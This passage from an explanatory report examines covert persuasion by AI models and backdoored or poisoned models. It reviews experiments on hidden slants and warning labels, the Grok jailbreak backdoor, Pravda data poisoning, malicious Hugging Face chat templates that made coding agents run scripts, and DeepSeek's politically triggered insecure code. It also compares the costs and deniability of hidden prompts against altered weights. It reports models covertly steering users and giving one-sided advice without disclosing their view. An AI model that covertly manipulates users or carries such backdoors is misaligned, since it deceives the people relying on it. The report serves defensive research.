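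The covert arguments shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, the covert arguments shifted answers by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by about 21. The covert effect was barely distinguishable from zero.

One reason is that the chatbot seldom had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in the covert group never saw a mention, even though Velez and colleagues added features to encourage talk about the economy. Other subjects would have given it even fewer chances, since immigration came up in 0.3% of conversations and abortion in 0.04%.

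Even among people who received at least one covert argument, Velez and colleagues estimate a shift of only 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. A typical covert conversation contained 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in an open one. More forceful arguments might have persuaded more people, but users already rated this restrained chatbot as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to recommend it.

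This is the best evidence for worrying less about a general political slant, and it supports Banerjee's doubt. But it covers only one policy and one cautious set of instructions, and the participants knew they were in a study. Velez and colleagues also point out that such a small effect could matter in a close election.

The result is less reassuring about the online pharmacy. A customer who asks whether a vaccine is safe has already raised the subject, so the model can give a direct false answer, which is much stronger than a passing remark. The customer may also act on the answer the same day. None of these experiments measured how often people believe such an answer or what they do next. Researchers could study this safely by using a harmless invented product and recording whether people check the answer elsewhere.

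### How long the effects last, and whether warnings help

In two studies, the effect of open persuasion had faded weeks later but not disappeared. Hackenburg and colleagues questioned some participants again after a month and found that 36% to 42% of the original effect remained. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that favoured it. Their views shifted by 0.168 standard deviations at first, and the shift was 0.101 three weeks later.

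Much less is known about covert slants, because the studies of writing assistants and budgets did not follow participants for long. Repeated exposure might make up for a weak effect, but the weekly surveys in the eight-week experiment showed no clear sign that it did.

Warnings have worked in some settings but not others. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told some of their 3,208 participants that language models can have motives and may present information selectively. The warning cut the change in participants' political attitudes by about half. Also telling them which side the model would argue made no clear difference. This is encouraging because defenders rarely know in advance what a hidden slant will be.

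In the *Science Advances* study, however, neither a warning beforehand nor an explanation afterwards reduced the influence of slanted writing suggestions. The "Sponsored" labels in the shopping experiment made no statistically significant difference to what people chose. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports that detailed labels made people think less well of a flattering chatbot but left them just as open to its advice.

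One possible explanation is that people can guard against an argument when they recognise it as one, and a half-finished sentence or a friendly recommendation is harder to recognise. Pointing out manipulation as it happens may work better. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), people who were shown a chatbot's manipulative tactics on screen during the conversation moved 3.3 points towards the chatbot's goal on a 100-point scale, compared with 15.3 points for people who weren't shown them. But somebody has to recognise the manipulation first, and a plain false statement about a vaccine may involve no tactic to point out.

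Distrust of models can also do harm. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) describes an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to correct people's mistaken beliefs. Short messages suggesting that it favoured the opposing party made the corrections 28% less effective. A public campaign about tampered models could therefore make people less willing to believe sound ones.

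### What has happened outside the laboratory

Public reports up to early December 2026 appear to contain no proven case of anyone training a hidden behaviour into a model and using it against unsuspecting people. The best-known examples are researchers' demonstrations. Huynh told Vice it was "rather unlikely" that anyone had deployed PoisonGPT. Pogorelec reported in November 2026 that Microsoft had seen no attacker use its Lazarus technique.

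One working backdoor in a commercial model seems to have been an accident. Banerjee reports that xAI trained Grok 4 on posts from the social network X, which included many prompts that a well-known security researcher had published for getting past models' safeguards. A very short prompt that referred to the researcher was then enough to remove Grok's safeguards. Banerjee knows of no evidence that the researcher planned this. The case shows that public text can plant a backdoor in a leading company's model despite whatever filtering the company does.

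Russia's Pravda network is a more deliberate effort, but its effect is less certain. Its roughly 150 websites have published millions of articles, apparently for AI companies' web crawlers to collect. In a preliminary study that Banerjee cites, 5% of chatbots' answers repeated disinformation, and the chatbots rarely referred to Pravda sites, almost always on subjects with little reliable coverage. A chatbot that searches the web could find such an article without any change to its weights. Banerjee found no good evidence that the articles had entered training data and altered a model's behaviour.

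Criminals have attacked people through model files. All five malicious models in Düzgün's scan were supposedly uncensored, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). Three instructed coding agents to download and run a script whenever a user typed a very common phrase. Hugging Face has since blocked all five, according to Dobler's *Hugging Face sperrt fünf KI-Modelle mit versteckten Befehlen für Schadsoftware* (2026).

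Those three models had a trigger, a harmful act and real targets, so they come closer than any other recorded case to the attack that researchers fear. But the attackers put the instruction in the chat template, so they did not have to train anything.

Some malicious "models" are ordinary malware. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a repository that contained a password-stealing program instead of weights. An AI agent had built the program, and the first computer it compromised was the agent's own. Hugging Face disabled 13 repositories the same day, and the security company JFrog found no sign that the program had reached anybody else.

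### DeepSeek's insecure code

The most disputed case concerns DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. That November, the American security company CrowdStrike reported that the model wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned subjects the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports an increase of up to 50% in severe flaws.

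CrowdStrike combined 50 coding tasks with 121 variations in wording and ran each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 tests, or 250 per variation, according to TechRadar's *DeepSeek took off as an AI superstar a year ago*. In the most striking result, reported by The Hacker News (2025), the model produced vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt had no sensitive terms and 27.2% of the time when it described an industrial control system in Tibet, although the location had no bearing on the programming.

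Chance could explain part of this. If both figures come from 250 tests, chance alone would probably produce an increase this large in one or two of 120 harmless variations. Chance is a weaker explanation for the whole pattern, because mentions of Falun Gong and the Uyghurs also led to less secure code.

Even if the effect is real, it would not prove sabotage. eSecurity Planet's *CrowdStrike Finds Bias Triggers That Weaken DeepSeek-R1 Code Safety* attributes it to associations formed during training, not a plan to weaken code. Training a model to avoid or disparage certain subjects could plausibly have this effect, much as training on insecure code changed other models' answers on unrelated topics. The faults are also fairly consistent with an accident, because TechRadar reports that some of the code was completely invalid, and a saboteur gains little from a program that doesn't run.

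CrowdStrike found firmer evidence of political restrictions in the model. The model sometimes planned a complete answer to a sensitive request and then refused to write the code. CrowdStrike tested the raw model without DeepSeek's app filters, so the refusals appear to come from the weights. But users can see a refusal, and a company that trains a model to refuse has not necessarily trained it to sabotage code.

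Models that nobody suspects of covert steering can also do it. Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, asked six recent models to choose sides on 220 questions with no correct answer, such as whether governments should cancel student debt. They then had a user who leaned towards one side ask for help thinking through each question. Replies criticised the user's position one-sidedly 46% of the time when the model had chosen the opposite side, and 16% of the time when it had chosen the same side. In 85% of these critical replies, the model did not disclose a view of its own.

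### What the lack of known cases is worth

Suppose one analyst believes there have been 20 serious attacks with covertly trained models, another believes there have been none, and an observer finds the two equally plausible. If each attack had a 5% chance of becoming public, the chance that all 20 would stay secret is:

0.95²⁰ = 0.36

The observer should then lower the probability of 20 attacks from 50% to about 26%. The empty record favours the second analyst's view, but the first analyst's view is still reasonable. If each attack had a 50% chance of becoming public, the chance that all 20 stayed secret would be about one in a million, and the observer could safely dismiss the first analyst's view.

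The chance of discovery depends on what the attack does. A coding agent that installs a password-stealing program leaves logs, network traffic and victims who complain, and security companies look for these signs. The lack of recorded cases is therefore fairly good evidence that such attacks through altered weights are not yet common. A model that recommends one supplier slightly too often leaves none of these signs. A victim would have to suspect the model, show that its behaviour was abnormal, and then prove that somebody intended it. CrowdStrike ran 30,250 tests on DeepSeek and showed that its behaviour was abnormal, but did not prove intent.

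### Why not just use a hidden prompt?

In May 2025 Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into answers about baseball and sinus treatments, as Velez and colleagues recount. Its maker, xAI, blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. The change required no training data or graphics card, and could reach users of a major chatbot immediately.

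The change was also too obvious to work well as covert persuasion. Users who asked about baseball noticed when the answer lectured them on South Africa, and newspapers soon reported it. A subtler prompt would probably have lasted longer, but the eight-week experiment suggests it would have changed few minds.

| | Hidden prompt | Altered weights |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | The time it takes to write | Often under $100 of computing for a simple behaviour, plus data and testing |
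| Reach | People who use the attacker's service, or a file with the attacker's template | Anyone who runs the model, whatever prompt they give it |
| Secrecy | Readable text for anyone with access to it | Numbers that do not reveal their purpose |
| Reversal | Seconds | Replacing the model, while downloaded copies stay altered |

A prompt may also control a model's opinions more reliably than fine-tuning does. Jakesch and colleagues tried fine-tuning, but their tuned models did not consistently take the intended side, so they used prompts instead. Hackenburg and colleagues trained two open-weight models on 9,000 of their most persuasive conversations and saw no significant gain in persuasion. They did better when a second model chose the most promising of at least 12 draft replies each time. That method requires control of the running service, so an attacker who only uploads weights could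 not use it.

A dishonest firm that uses a hidden prompt in its own chatbot would mainly worry that an employee will read or leak the text. An outsider might also notice that the chatbot's answers have changed, and Velez and colleagues recommend independent audits to look for such changes. These audits would work less well on a downloaded model that was slanted from the start, because there would be no earlier answers to compare.

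An attacker who uploads a model for others to run has more reason to alter the weights. The November malware shows that a hidden prompt can travel with the file, but anyone who opens the template can read it, and a company that uses its own template removes the attack without knowing it was there. An implanted behaviour can survive both inspection and replacement of the template. An insider who can influence training also has more reason to alter the weights if they have no access to the live service or if colleagues review every change to the prompt.

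Putting the bias in a model's weights also makes it easier for an attacker to deny responsibility. A system prompt that tells a model to favour a minister is written evidence of a plot, but if the model learned the bias in training, investigators are left arguing over whether it was intended, as people do about DeepSeek. However, training the bias into the model takes more work than writing a prompt and is less reliable, and the attacker cannot recall copies of the model if something goes wrong.
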